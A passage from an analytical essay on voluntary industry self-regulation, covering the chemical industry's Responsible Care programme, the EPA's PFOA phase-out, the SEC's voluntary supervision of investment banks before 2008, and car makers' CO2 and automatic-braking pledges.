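The 1986 act made that comparison possible in the United States by creating the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database in which factories report each year how much of each listed chemical they release. Plants with at least ten full-time employees must report if they make or process more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or use more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. The duty applies whether or not the owner belongs to the trade association, and the figures begin in 1987, before the American programme started. Researchers could therefore compare members with non-members, and both with their own earlier releases. The inventory is a good but imperfect record because the plants supply their own figures.

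King and Lenox used it to study 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. The association had 130 members in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and they owned roughly a third of the plants. King and Lenox first weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much each plant would normally emit, given its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and scored it by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

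Larger and better-known firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, as were firms with high emissions for their size and sector. Adverse selection predicts the last pattern, though members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms.

Members improved no faster than non-members after the programme began. In the models that compared firms with one another, members improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each firm with its own past, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but this test was weak because it relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

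The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. In one of the models, the annual rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while the members' rate rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggested that Responsible Care might have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. If that attention led those firms to cut emissions, the programme did some good, but a comparison between members and non-members would count this against it. Members might also have made their easiest cuts earlier. Neither possibility supports the association's claim that its codes made members improve.

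### Did members pollute more because they joined?

Firms choose whether to join, which makes it difficult to compare members with non-members. A company that finds pollution hard to cut may join for help or to improve its reputation, which would make the programme look less effective than it is. A company that joins when it was about to cut pollution anyway would make the programme look more effective than it is.

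Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate the effects of joining Responsible Care from the decision to join. They looked for facts that made a firm more likely to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant they were examining, such as the situation of the firm's other plants. If Dow faces local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, it has more reason to join, and its Louisiana plant then becomes a member too. The New Jersey pressure should not otherwise change what the Louisiana plant emits. This assumption fails if engineers carry cleaner methods from one plant to the other, as they well might in a large company, although the researchers' statistical checks did not reject it.

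The final version of the study, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so joining set a plant back by the equivalent of nearly four years. Pollution at a member's plant could still have fallen every year, but more slowly than it would have outside the programme.

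The size of the estimate is uncertain. An earlier version of the study, which covered 2,735 plants and measured air pollution per employee, found no significant effect in most models and an increase of 7–9% in some. The unadjusted figures in that version favoured the programme, because members' air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year in the 1990s and non-members' by only 2.6%. But members started out much dirtier, and King and Lenox had found that dirty plants tend to improve faster whether or not they are members. The case against Responsible Care therefore depends on how well the researchers adjusted for this difference. The study gives good reason to doubt that the programme reduced pollution, but weaker reason to believe that it caused a 15.9% increase.

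King and Lenox had suggested why membership might do harm. A company that joins looks much like every other member, and after an accident it can point to the codes as proof that it followed normal practice. Regulators and campaigners may then put less pressure on it, so it has less reason to spend money on cleaner equipment.

### Fewer accidents, at least at first

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a far more favourable result for safety in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, also published in 2013. They studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, looking at accidents serious enough that companies had to report them to OSHA, meaning those that killed at least one worker or put three in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members'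 plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants.

The smaller figure is easier to believe. Li and colleagues counted 150 such accidents in 21,741 plant-years between 1995 and 2010, or about 0.7 per 100 plants a year. A fall of 2.99 would be more than four times that entire rate, although the rate comes from a slightly later period. The same method also estimated a fall of 5.75 for process accidents and breaches of the codes, which is larger than its estimate for all accidents, even though these are only some of them. Even the smaller reduction would save about $180 million a year.

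The benefit may not have lasted. When Li and colleagues applied a similar method to data from 1995 to 2010, they found no significant difference in accidents that they could attribute to membership. They suggested that the programme had helped mainly in its early years, or that other companies had since caught up. OSHA's 1992 rule, which applied to both members and non-members, may have reduced the difference.

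A company has more reason to prevent explosions than to reduce routine emissions, which may be why the two sets of studies differ. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, stops production and injures its workers, so B in the earlier condition for keeping a pledge is large for safety. Detection is also almost certain, since everyone nearby hears the blast. Most of the harm from routine emissions falls on people outside the plant, who may never learn of it, while the company pays for the equipment that would prevent it. Shared safety advice can work without punishment, because a manager who learns how to avoid a fire wants to use that knowledge.

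Interviews at 16 medium-sized member companies in the mid-1990s also suggested that the programme affected some activities much more than others. All 16 had begun auditing the safety of the carriers transporting their chemicals, and nearly all had involved employees more in local community relations. Beyond that, some had done little more than write down what they already did, while others had reorganised their environmental work and put senior managers in charge of it.

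One of the findings may also be wrong. The pollution and accident studies used similar data and similar adjustments for firms' decision to join, so a flaw in the method could affect both.

### Outside certification

In June 2002 the association approved the reform its critics had wanted, which required members to have an independent auditor certify them every three years. The requirement took effect in 2005, and all members had to complete the first round by the end of 2007. If Responsible Care had failed only because nobody checked, members' results should have improved.

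Researchers have not found that requiring third-party certification reduced emissions or accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions at 821 member and non-member plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect from the requirement. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Serious accidents are so rare that the accident study could have missed a moderate improvement. Emissions are much easier to measure, so the emissions result is stronger evidence against certification.

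The likely reason is that auditors were checking a management system. A plant can pass such an audit by having a pollution policy, a responsible manager and a schedule of reviews, even if its emissions stay the same. Certification made it more likely that someone would notice a breach, but failing to cut pollution was usually not a breach.

Chemical industries in nearly 70 economies now have a version of the programme. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits, and that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. It gives no figure for non-members, so readers cannot tell how much of the fall is due to the programme.

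### The 2006 promise to phase out PFOA

Manufacturers use perfluorooctanoic acid, or PFOA, to make non-stick coatings such as Teflon. It hardly breaks down in the environment, stays in the human body for years, and causes developmental problems in laboratory animals. By the early 2000s scientists had found it in the blood of the general American population. No federal rule limited its production, but in 2003 the EPA began negotiating agreements, some of them enforceable, for companies to supply missing data on the chemical.

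DuPont, which made Teflon, was already in serious legal trouble. In December 2005 it agreed to pay $10.25 million to settle charges that it had broken federal law over PFOA, and to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. The EPA (2005) announced that the fine was the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained. DuPont also faced a federal criminal investigation and had set aside $108 million for a class action over polluted water in Ohio and West Virginia, according to *DuPont fined $16.5 million by the EPA*, a news summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Medical monitoring of residents could cost the company up to $235 million more.

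The following month the EPA invited eight companies, including DuPont and 3M, to join its PFOA Stewardship Program. *EPA Seeks to Eliminate Public Exposure To Teflon Chemical* (Environmental Protection, 2006) reports that each company would cut PFOA in its factory emissions and products by 95% from 2000 levels by 2010. The target covered operations worldwide and included chemicals that can turn into PFOA and close relatives with longer carbon chains. Each company would then "work toward eliminating" all these chemicals by 2015, a looser promise than the 95% cut. All eight accepted by 1 March 2006, and they sent the EPA baseline figures that October and public progress reports every year afterwards.

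In interim results reproduced in Thomasnet's *Voluntary Effort Makes Progress in Reducing LCPFCs*, the EPA named DuPont, 3M, Daikin and Solvay Solexis as having met the 2010 target. It did not name the other four companies, but it said that all eight were on track for 2015. The EPA's *Fact Sheet* reports that all eight met the programme's final goals. Most stopped making and importing the long-chain chemicals and switched to alternatives, and the rest left the industry.

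The companies measured their own progress, and the public cannot check all of it. In the EPA (2017) summary of their final reports, Asahi's entry gives zero for both emissions and product content, but Arkema's is a single sentence saying that the company met the goals. The published tables leave out figures that companies claimed as confidential.

Independent blood tests by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention show that average PFOA levels in Americans' blood fell by more than 70% between 1999–2000 and 2017–2018. The pledge was only one cause of the fall. 3M, then the main American producer, announced in May 2000 that it would stop making PFOA, so cuts it had already planned counted towards its target. Lawsuits against DuPont would probably have pushed it to move away from the chemical anyway. The programme probably had the most effect on companies that faced less legal pressure,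 but no one has measured this.

The phase-out was much easier to enforce than Responsible Care. The companies had promised a specific reduction by a specific date, so the EPA could have named any company that missed its target. A company that kept selling PFOA after 2006 would also have risked lawsuits like those DuPont faced. C was lower than it would have been for one company acting alone, because the main competitors were giving up the chemical together and could develop substitutes.

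Manufacturers outside the group, notably in China, could still make PFOA and sell products containing it in the United States. In 2020 the EPA issued a rule requiring companies to notify it before making or importing certain long-chain chemicals, so it can review and restrict the use. By then the eight companies had little to lose from the rule, because it mainly restrained competitors who had never made the promise.

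The companies had developed more than 150 replacement chemicals by the time of the interim results. Many were shorter-chain members of the same chemical family, PFAS, which also last a very long time in the environment. DuPont replaced PFOA in Teflon production with GenX. GenX leaves the human body much faster than PFOA, but in 2017 people in Wilmington, North Carolina, learned that it had reached their drinking water from a plant upstream on the Cape Fear River. A 2021 EPA assessment reported damage to the liver, kidneys and immune system in exposed animals. The EPA limited GenX in drinking water to 10 parts per trillion in 2024, but announced a year later that it intended to withdraw the limit.

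## Wall Street investment banks under voluntary supervision, 2004 to 2008

In 2004 and 2005, America's five largest investment banks volunteered for supervision by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). This was a much stronger check than the self-assessment that chemical manufacturers used for most of the 1990s. Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five banks, met the SEC's capital and liquidity standards until the week it collapsed in March 2008. By the end of September, Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell itself, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had come under Federal Reserve supervision. There is good evidence that SEC supervisors saw serious problems at Bear Stearns and did little about them. The evidence is weak that a change in the capital rules that came with the programme was to blame, as critics often claim.

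### A gap in American law

Each large investment bank was a group of companies under one parent, the holding company. The SEC already regulated the group's broker-dealer, which traded securities for customers and for the bank itself, but no agency had explicit authority over the holding company. American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report* traced this gap to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which did not require these holding companies to report their capital, maintain liquidity or limit their leverage. Losses elsewhere in a group could therefore threaten its broker-dealer before the SEC knew about them.

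A European directive of 2002 required American financial groups operating in Europe to show that a regulator at home supervised the whole group. The investment banks had no such regulator, so they might face extra capital charges in Europe or have to set up a separate holding company there.

The SEC offered to be that regulator. In June 2004 it created the Consolidated Supervised Entities (CSE) programme by amending its own rules, without a new act of Congress. A bank that joined satisfied the Europeans and received an exemption from the SEC's standard capital rule, so its broker-dealer could use the bank's own mathematical models to calculate how much capital it needed. In return, the holding company consented to supervision of the whole group, and it could withdraw that consent at any time.

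### How the supervision worked

Much of the public evidence about the programme comes from *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), an audit by the SEC's own Office of Inspector General. Each bank agreed to keep a documented system for controlling risk, send the SEC regular financial reports, and let it examine the records of any affiliate that had no other main regulator.

The main measure of safety was a capital ratio from the international Basel standards for banks. It divides a bank's capital by its assets, weighted by how risky they appear. The SEC set the threshold at 10%, the level at which the Federal Reserve considered a bank "well-capitalized". A bank with $330 billion of assets and an average weight of 30% would have $99 billion of weighted assets, so $10 billion of capital would meet the threshold, even though the bank would have $33 of assets for every $1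 of capital.

Each bank also had to hold enough cash and easily sold securities to survive for a year without unsecured loans (loans not backed by collateral). From 2006, the minimum reserve was $5 billion for Bear Stearns and $10 billion for each of the others.

Only about 13 SEC staff monitored the banks, in teams of three, mainly through meetings and the banks' own filings. Another seven carried out inspections, while FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, inspected the broker-dealers. The SEC approved four of the five banks before its inspectors had finished examining them. In March 2007 it began moving inspections of the holding companies to the Division of Trading and Markets, which ran the programme. Eighteen months later, the division had not completed any. It said that three were under way or nearly finished, and that its inspection unit had existed for only nine months.

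The rules also called for an external audit of each bank's risk controls. The division let the banks' internal auditors do this instead. It argued that outside accountants, afraid of being sued, would have agreed only to a checklist review, and that internal auditors would examine the controls more thoroughly. That may be true, but the decision left the banks' own employees checking the controls the whole programme relied on.

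Officials gave conflicting accounts of what the examiners could require. The division insisted it had always had broad authority to make a bank raise capital or shrink. But it also said the holding companies had no capital requirement, only a duty to report their capital ratio, and that a ratio below 10% was not necessarily a violation. Albert Kyle, a finance professor who advised the inspector general, found no sign the staff had pressed Bear Stearns to raise capital before March 2008. He thought they acted as though they could not do so while the bank's ratio stayed above 10%.

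### The warnings at Bear Stearns

Before the SEC admitted Bear Stearns in November 2005, its staff knew that the bank's holdings of mortgage securities had been growing for years and had at times exceeded the bank's internal limits. The staff made no effort to restrict these holdings.

The supervisors also knew that Bear Stearns was poorly equipped to judge mortgage securities. In 2006 its risk managers were mainly experts in exotic derivatives, although its business was increasingly in mortgages. The people who checked the pricing models sat at the same desk as the traders, which made it harder for them to be independent. The inspector general reported that a proper review of the mortgage models should have taken place before the subprime crisis broke in February 2007. Bear Stearns had still not finished that review when it collapsed.

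In the spring of 2006 the staff looked into problems at a Bear Stearns subsidiary. Kyle thought they had identified exactly the kinds of risk that became the subprime crisis within a year. But they did not push the bank to reduce its exposure, or to add a collapse of the subprime market to the scenarios it planned for. In 2005 the bank had itself proposed several tests of how it would fare in a mortgage downturn, but Kyle found no document showing that it ran them before 2007.

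Two hedge funds managed by Bear Stearns collapsed in June 2007. The bank had lent to one of them against mortgage securities and now carried the risk of any further fall in the securities' value. Kyle found no evidence that the staff made the bank set aside significantly more capital for this risk. In July the bank reported losses of $570 million for the month.

The SEC lost track of some warnings. When inspections moved to the Division of Trading and Markets, the division assumed that the office previously responsible for them would follow up its earlier findings, but that office thought this was no longer its job. Staff recorded some problems only in emails and memos, and when auditors asked how the SEC had resolved 20 of them, staff sometimes had to do detailed research to find out.

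### A bank that passed its tests

Bear Stearns's liquidity reserves rose from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to $21 billion in early March 2008, over four times the minimum under the liquidity standard. But the standard's one-year test assumed that lenders would always make loans against good collateral. Bear Stearns had doubts about this, and from late 2006 it arranged guaranteed credit in advance and used a 60-day test that did not assume such loans would be available.

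In the week of 10 March 2008, lenders refused to lend to Bear Stearns even against high-quality securities. The bank ran short of cash within days, and on 16 March JP Morgan agreed to buy it with support from the Federal Reserve. According to the bank's own figures, which the auditors did not recalculate, its capital had stayed above the required level. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, blamed a loss of confidence rather than a shortage of capital. The SEC's inspector general replied that the two were hard to separate, since lenders might have kept lending to a bank with more capital.

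### The division's objections

The Division of Trading and Markets called the audit "fundamentally flawed in its process, premises, analysis, and key findings". It complained that the auditors had not interviewed its senior managers, that Kyle had spent only three hours with its staff before writing his part, and that he had relied on informal notes. The inspector general replied that auditors had spoken with the division's management every week for five months, and that the division had ignored two sets of questions about its objections. The division still accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it.

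The division's objections on substance deserve more weight. It argued that everyone in the market knew Bear Stearns specialised in mortgages, and that its own job was to make sure the bank measured and controlled its risks, not to choose the bank's business. It said the bank had hired more people to check its models and had completed several reviews. It also pointed out that regulators elsewhere had not planned for secured lending to disappear. The division compared itself to a builder who puts up a ten-foot levee when international standards require eight feet, and then faces a fifteen-foot storm surge.

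This is a reasonable defence of the liquidity test, which looks much worse in hindsight than it did in 2006, but a weaker defence of how the division handled the mortgage securities, because staff had watched that risk grow for years. The audit does not claim that poor supervision caused the collapse. A smaller mortgage portfolio would have reduced the bank's losses, but nobody can say whether it would have prevented the run.

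### The end of the programme

On 15 September 2008, Lehman Brothers announced that it would file for bankruptcy, and Bank of America announced that it would buy Merrill Lynch. Six days later, the Federal Reserve approved applications from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to become bank holding companies, which put them under its statutory oversight. The SEC then had no investment banking group left to supervise, and it ended the programme on 26 September.

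In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), Cox said the previous six months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that banks' freedom to opt in or out weakened the SEC's perceived mandate. In July he had asked Congress for compulsory powers, including powers to set capital standards and make a weakening bank sell parts of its business.

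Cox had a stake in this explanation because it put much of the blame on Congress for failing to give his agency authority. The most popular alternative explanation is that the SEC's own 2004 rule was at fault.

### Did the 2004 rule let the banks borrow more?

Leverage is the ratio of a bank's assets to its shareholders' equity. At Bear Stearns it was about 33 to 1 before the collapse, so a fall of roughly 3% in the value of its assets would have wiped out that equity. In August 2008 Lee Pickard, a former SEC official, argued in a newspaper article that the old rule had limited a broker-dealer's debt to about 12 times its capital and that the 2004 amendment had removed the limit. Many people concluded that the SEC had let leverage rise from 12 to 33. Naked Capitalism's *Debunking the Myth That an SEC Capital Rule Change Helped Cause the Crisis* (2012) named the economists Joseph Stiglitz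 and Alan Blinder among those who blamed the rule change for soaring leverage.

The comparison sets a capital rule for the broker-dealer against a figure, 33 to 1, for the whole group, which had no leverage limit before 2004 either. The debt limit had not restricted these broker-dealers. Since 1975 the rule had let them instead hold capital equal to at least 2% of certain sums, mostly money that customers owed them. The SEC's Division of Trading and Markets said that all the banks in the programme used this alternative. The Aleph Blog noted that it allowed secured lending of up to 50 times capital.

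The banks' history also counts against the claim. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at four of the five groups in *Financial Crisis Highlights Need to Improve Oversight of Leverage at Financial Institutions* (2009). Three had leverage of at least 28 to 1 at the end of 1998, higher than at the end of 2006. In a 2012 review of 21 books on the crisis, the economist Andrew Lo used the episode to show how a false account can spread. Marginal Revolution's *Andrew Lo reviews 21 books on the financial crisis* (2011) quoted his conclusion that the amendment "did nothing to change the leverage restrictions" on these firms.

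The Baseline Scenario's *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?* (2012) pointed out that the rule could still have had a smaller, indirect effect. Suppose a broker-dealer has $8 billion of capital before deductions for risk. The standard formula deducts $4 billion, but the bank's own models deduct only $2.5 billion. Switching to the models lets the parent take out $1.5 billion and still leave the broker-dealer with $4 billion of net capital. The parent can use that money to expand another business without raising any from shareholders, which increases the group's leverage. The post offers only a guess at how much this added to leverage between 2004 and 2007, which is "perhaps not that much". The GAO's figures do not settle the question, because leverage in 2006 might have been even lower under the old rule.

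### How much the right to leave mattered

A supervisor can demand less of a bank that is free to leave. Suppose membership saves a bank $200 million a year, and the SEC tells it to sell mortgage securities that earn $300 million a year more than safer assets would. A bank that cares only about its current profits will leave. To keep the bank under supervision, the agency has to limit itself to demands that cost the bank less than membership saves it. That may leave the largest risks in place, because they are often the most profitable. The cigarette code failed for the same reason, as Lorillard left once low-tar advertising became worth more than membership.

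None of the five investment banks left the SEC's program before the crisis. They had good reason to stay, because without a group supervisor they would have faced the European restrictions. But some of them also owned savings institutions, which put them under another federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, and the Europeans might have accepted its supervision instead. The right to leave can weaken a supervisor even if no bank uses it. The Division of Trading and Markets told the auditors that this right created tension whenever the SEC wanted to impose stricter requirements. The published audit gives no example, however, of the staff dropping a demand because a bank might leave.

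The SEC was also lax in running a compulsory programme, which required 146 broker-dealers to report on risks elsewhere in their groups. The inspector general published an audit of that programme on the same day as the Bear Stearns audit. Nearly a third of the firms had failed to file the required documents, the SEC had not enforced the requirement, and staff reviewed only six firms' filings in depth. Congressman Edward Markey, who wrote the 1990 law behind the programme, said the SEC had failed to implement it diligently, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC criticized for poor oversight of brokerage firms*.

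Regulators with full legal powers did little better. IndyMac, a savings bank under statutory oversight, failed in July 2008, and the government took over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac that September. In *Financial Regulation* (2009), the GAO reported that regulators had found many weaknesses in large financial institutions' risk management before the crisis but took no forceful action until it began, partly because the institutions still looked financially strong and their managers had promised to improve.

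The survival of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley is not good evidence for statutory oversight either. The Federal Reserve began supervising them only at the height of the crisis, and it could also lend them money, which the SEC could not do for Bear Stearns.

Cox was probably right that letting banks leave the programme at will was a flaw, but a law would have fixed only part of the problem. It could have given the SEC a clear power to make Bear Stearns sell mortgage securities in 2006. But the officials running the programme believed that a bank should choose its own business, so they might well not have used that power.

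## Car makers: a missed emissions target and a kept braking promise

Car makers have made two promises whose outcomes are easy to check, because each had a numerical target, a deadline and published yearly results. In 1998 European manufacturers promised to cut the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of their new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, but they missed the target by 12 grams. In 2016, 20 manufacturers promised to fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all new American cars by the production year starting in September 2022, and all 20 did. The braking promise was easier to keep, and each company was individually responsible for keeping it.

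### The 1998 agreement on emissions

In the mid-1990s the European Union's governments wanted new cars to emit an average of 120 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. No EU law limited these emissions, and the industry hoped to avoid one, according to IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005). The European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) offered to reach an average of 140 grams by 2008, about 25% below the 1995 average of 185 grams. The Japanese and Korean associations made the same promise for 2009.

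The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 5 February 1999 on the reduction of CO2 emissions* (1999) set out the terms. ACEA's members would reach the 2008 target "collectively" and would try to reach 165 to 170 grams by 2003. The Commission, which proposes EU laws, also stated there that it intended to propose one if ACEA missed the target or made too little progress, unless the causes were outside the industry's control.

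The 2003 target was too easy to give much warning that the 2008 target would be missed. A steady fall from 185 grams in 1995 to 140 in 2008 would have brought the average to about 157 by 2003. A carmakers' association that reached 165 that year would have made only 20 of the 45 grams of cuts in eight years, leaving 25 for the last five. According to Just Auto's *CO2 emissions from new cars falling in Europe*, ACEA put its average at 163 grams as early as 2002, but suggested that further cuts would be much harder and could be costly.

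The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community’s integrated approach* (2010) gives each association's average in grams per kilometre, adjusted for a change in the test:

| Year | European (ACEA) | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 169.2 | 179.6 | 184.2 |
| 2001 | 167.0 | 176.6 | 185.5 |
| 2002 | 164.4 | 173.7 | 183.5 |
| 2003 | 162.5 | 172.0 | 178.7 |
| 2004 | 160.7 | 169.7 | 167.5 |
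| 2005 | 160.0 | 166.2 | 166.6 |
| 2006 | 159.7 | 161.4 | 164.3 |
| 2007 | 157.0 | 159.5 | 161.1 |
| 2008 | 152.3 | 153.7 | 151.5 |
| 2009 | 145.1 | 142.6 | 141.8 |

By 2008 ACEA's members had made a little under three quarters of the promised cut. Their average emissions fell by only 1 gram between 2004 and 2006, so they needed to cut almost 20 more in the next two years to meet the target.

The public found this out slowly. The 2004 figures were due to appear some 20 months after the year ended, according to *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars*, a briefing by the clean-transport campaign group Transport & Environment. In its report on that year, reproduced by EU Monitor, the Commission called the growing gap "a cause of concern" but promised only to keep monitoring it closely.

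### Why the European companies fell short

The target applied to the industry as a whole, not to individual firms. If a manufacturer with 10% of ACEA's sales cut its own average by 10 grams, the association's average would fall by 1 gram, and competitors could free ride on that cut. A company that did nothing also ran little risk of exposure through the official reports, because they gave averages for each association. Both B and p in the earlier condition for keeping a pledge were therefore low.

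Buyers were also choosing heavier and more powerful cars. The average new car gained 32 kilograms between 2004 and 2007, and average engine power rose from 77 kilowatts in 2002 to 84 in 2007. A heavier car needs more energy to move, which offsets part of the gain from a better engine. The effect is clearest for diesel cars in the European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010). Between 2004 and 2007 the average new diesel gained 47 kilograms, and its emissions stayed at about 156 grams. Petrol cars hardly changed in weight, and their emissions fell from 170 grams to about 162. Some of this difference may come from buyers of large cars switching from petrol to diesel.

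Manufacturers could fairly say that they sold what people wanted, but they also decided which models to develop, advertise and discount. The pledge gave no individual company a reason to steer buyers towards lighter cars.

The Japanese and Korean associations also had a collective target and came within 3 grams of it, so a collective target does not guarantee failure. But they had an extra year, and the recession changed what people bought in 2009, when ACEA's members were only about 5 grams above 140.

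### The 2009 regulation

In February 2007 the Commission announced that it would propose a law by mid-2008 (European Parliament, 2007). The EU adopted the law in April 2009. It set an average of 130 grams for new cars, which applied to 65% of each manufacturer's cars in 2012 and to all of them from 2015.

Unlike the pledge, the law gave each manufacturer its own target, which depended on the weight of its cars:

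target = 130 + 0.0457 × (M − 1,372)

where M is the average mass of the manufacturer's new cars in kilograms. A company whose cars averaged 1,572 kilograms had a target of about 139 grams. Until 2018, a manufacturer that missed its target owed €5 per car for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. A company that sold a million cars and missed by 5 grams would owe €235 million for the year. From 2019 every gram cost €95.

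The average new car emitted 119.5 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 2015, and the industry had met the law's 130-gram target two years early. Official emissions fell by about 1.9 grams a year between 2000 and 2007, and by 4.9 grams a year between 2007 and 2015. The law was only one cause of the faster decline. Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) attributed the fuel-saving models that companies launched in 2008 to record oil prices and new CO2-based car taxes as well as the coming regulation. The law was fairly lenient. It required 130 grams by 2015, while the industry had promised 140 by 2008 and governments had first hoped for 120 by 2005.

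The more serious objection is that much of the improvement happened only in the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official test results with fuel records from drivers and company fleets. It found that real emissions exceeded the official figure by about 9% for cars sold in 2001 and by 42% for those sold in 2015. If those gaps apply to the official averages, real emissions fell by 8%, from about 185 grams to 170, while official emissions fell by 30%. Manufacturers had learned to prepare cars for the test, often within its rules, and doing so helped them avoid fines, which were based on test results. The EU began to introduce a more realistic test in 2017.

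### The 2016 promise on automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or other sensors to detect an imminent crash, and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In 2016 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had the power to require it, and safety campaigners had petitioned for a rule. Instead, NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, negotiated a pledge with car makers. The 20 companies that signed made more than 99% of the cars sold in the United States, according to IIHS (2016).

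Each company promised to fit the brakes to at least 95% of its cars and trucks weighing up to 8,500 pounds, with later deadlines for heavier trucks and for vehicles with manual gearboxes. The brakes had to slow the car by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. The car also had to warn the driver of a likely collision.

Each company sent a public letter of commitment and then reported its figures every year. IIHS and NHTSA tracked them with help from Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation. The companies counted their own cars and vouched for their own brakes, and a company that missed the target faced no fine. But the results named every company. The table gives the share of light vehicles with qualifying brakes for some of them, in percent, for production years ending on 31 August:

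| Company | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Toyota | 92 | 97 | 97 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Ford | 65 | 91 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| Porsche | 38 | 55 | 59 | 70 | 96 |
| General Motors | 29 | 47 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
| Fiat Chrysler (later Stellantis) | 10 | 14 | 43 | 96 | 96 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 |

Tesla, Mercedes-Benz, Audi and Volvo had met the target by 2019. BMW, Hyundai, Mazda, Subaru, Toyota and Volkswagen followed in 2020, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). Ford and Honda met it in 2021, and Mitsubishi, Nissan and Stellantis in 2022. General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Kia, Maserati and Porsche were the last to meet it, in 2023, the final year allowed.

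Many companies would have fitted the brakes anyway. When they signed, automatic braking was already standard on 17 of the 194 most popular models and optional on another 71. The late finishers are better evidence that the pledge mattered. General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche each raised the share of its cars with automatic braking by about 25 percentage points in the last year, which suggests that they were working to the deadline.

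The promise on heavier trucks was weaker than it sounded. In 2016 the companies said the brakes would be standard on virtually all trucks between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds by September 2025. But IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) applied the 95% test to each company's whole output. General Motors already passed in 2023, although only 6% of its heavier trucks had the brakes.

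### What safety ratings added

Companies had a commercial reason to fit automatic brakes, because they advertise their safety ratings. NHTSA added automatic braking to its ratings programme from the 2018 model year, and IIHS made it a condition of its safety awards. About 65% of new vehicles in the 2022 model year passed NHTSA's braking tests. Two earlier technologies, electronic stability control and rear visibility systems, had reached only about 70% of vehicles while NHTSA relied on ratings to promote them. Roughly 90% of light vehicles made in 2022 had some form of automatic braking. The pledge may explain part of that difference, but it also set an easier test.

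These figures measure what companies fitted, not how many extra cars a good rating sold. But manufacturers clearly believe that ratings matter. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025) reported that they "covet" five-star ratings, and that NHTSA delayed tougher rating tests by a year after their trade group complained that the agency had not published the test procedures.

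### A low standard and the crashes it prevented

Critics attacked the pledge as soon as the companies made it. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety said the braking standard was so low that it would save few lives, if any (Lowy, 2016, *Automakers agree to put automatic braking in cars by 2022*). Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, said the long deadline was meant to save the companies money.

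NHTSA later agreed with much of the first criticism. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the agency's 2024 rule, notes that the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur above 25 mph, the top speed in the pledge's tests. In 2019, only about 1% of fatal rear-end crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less. The pledge also did not require braking systems to detect pedestrians.

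Even the low standard was useful, because a car that slows from 25 to 15 mph before hitting a stationary car carries 64% less energy into the crash. Most companies also fitted better automatic braking systems than they had promised. By 2022 most standard systems earned the top grade in the IIHS test, and many could detect pedestrians, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022).

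There is good evidence that automatic braking works. IIHS found that, combined with a collision warning, it cut rear-end crashes by half. A 2025 study by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, which includes car makers and NHTSA, estimated reductions of 46% for 2015–2017 models and 52% for 2021–2023 models.

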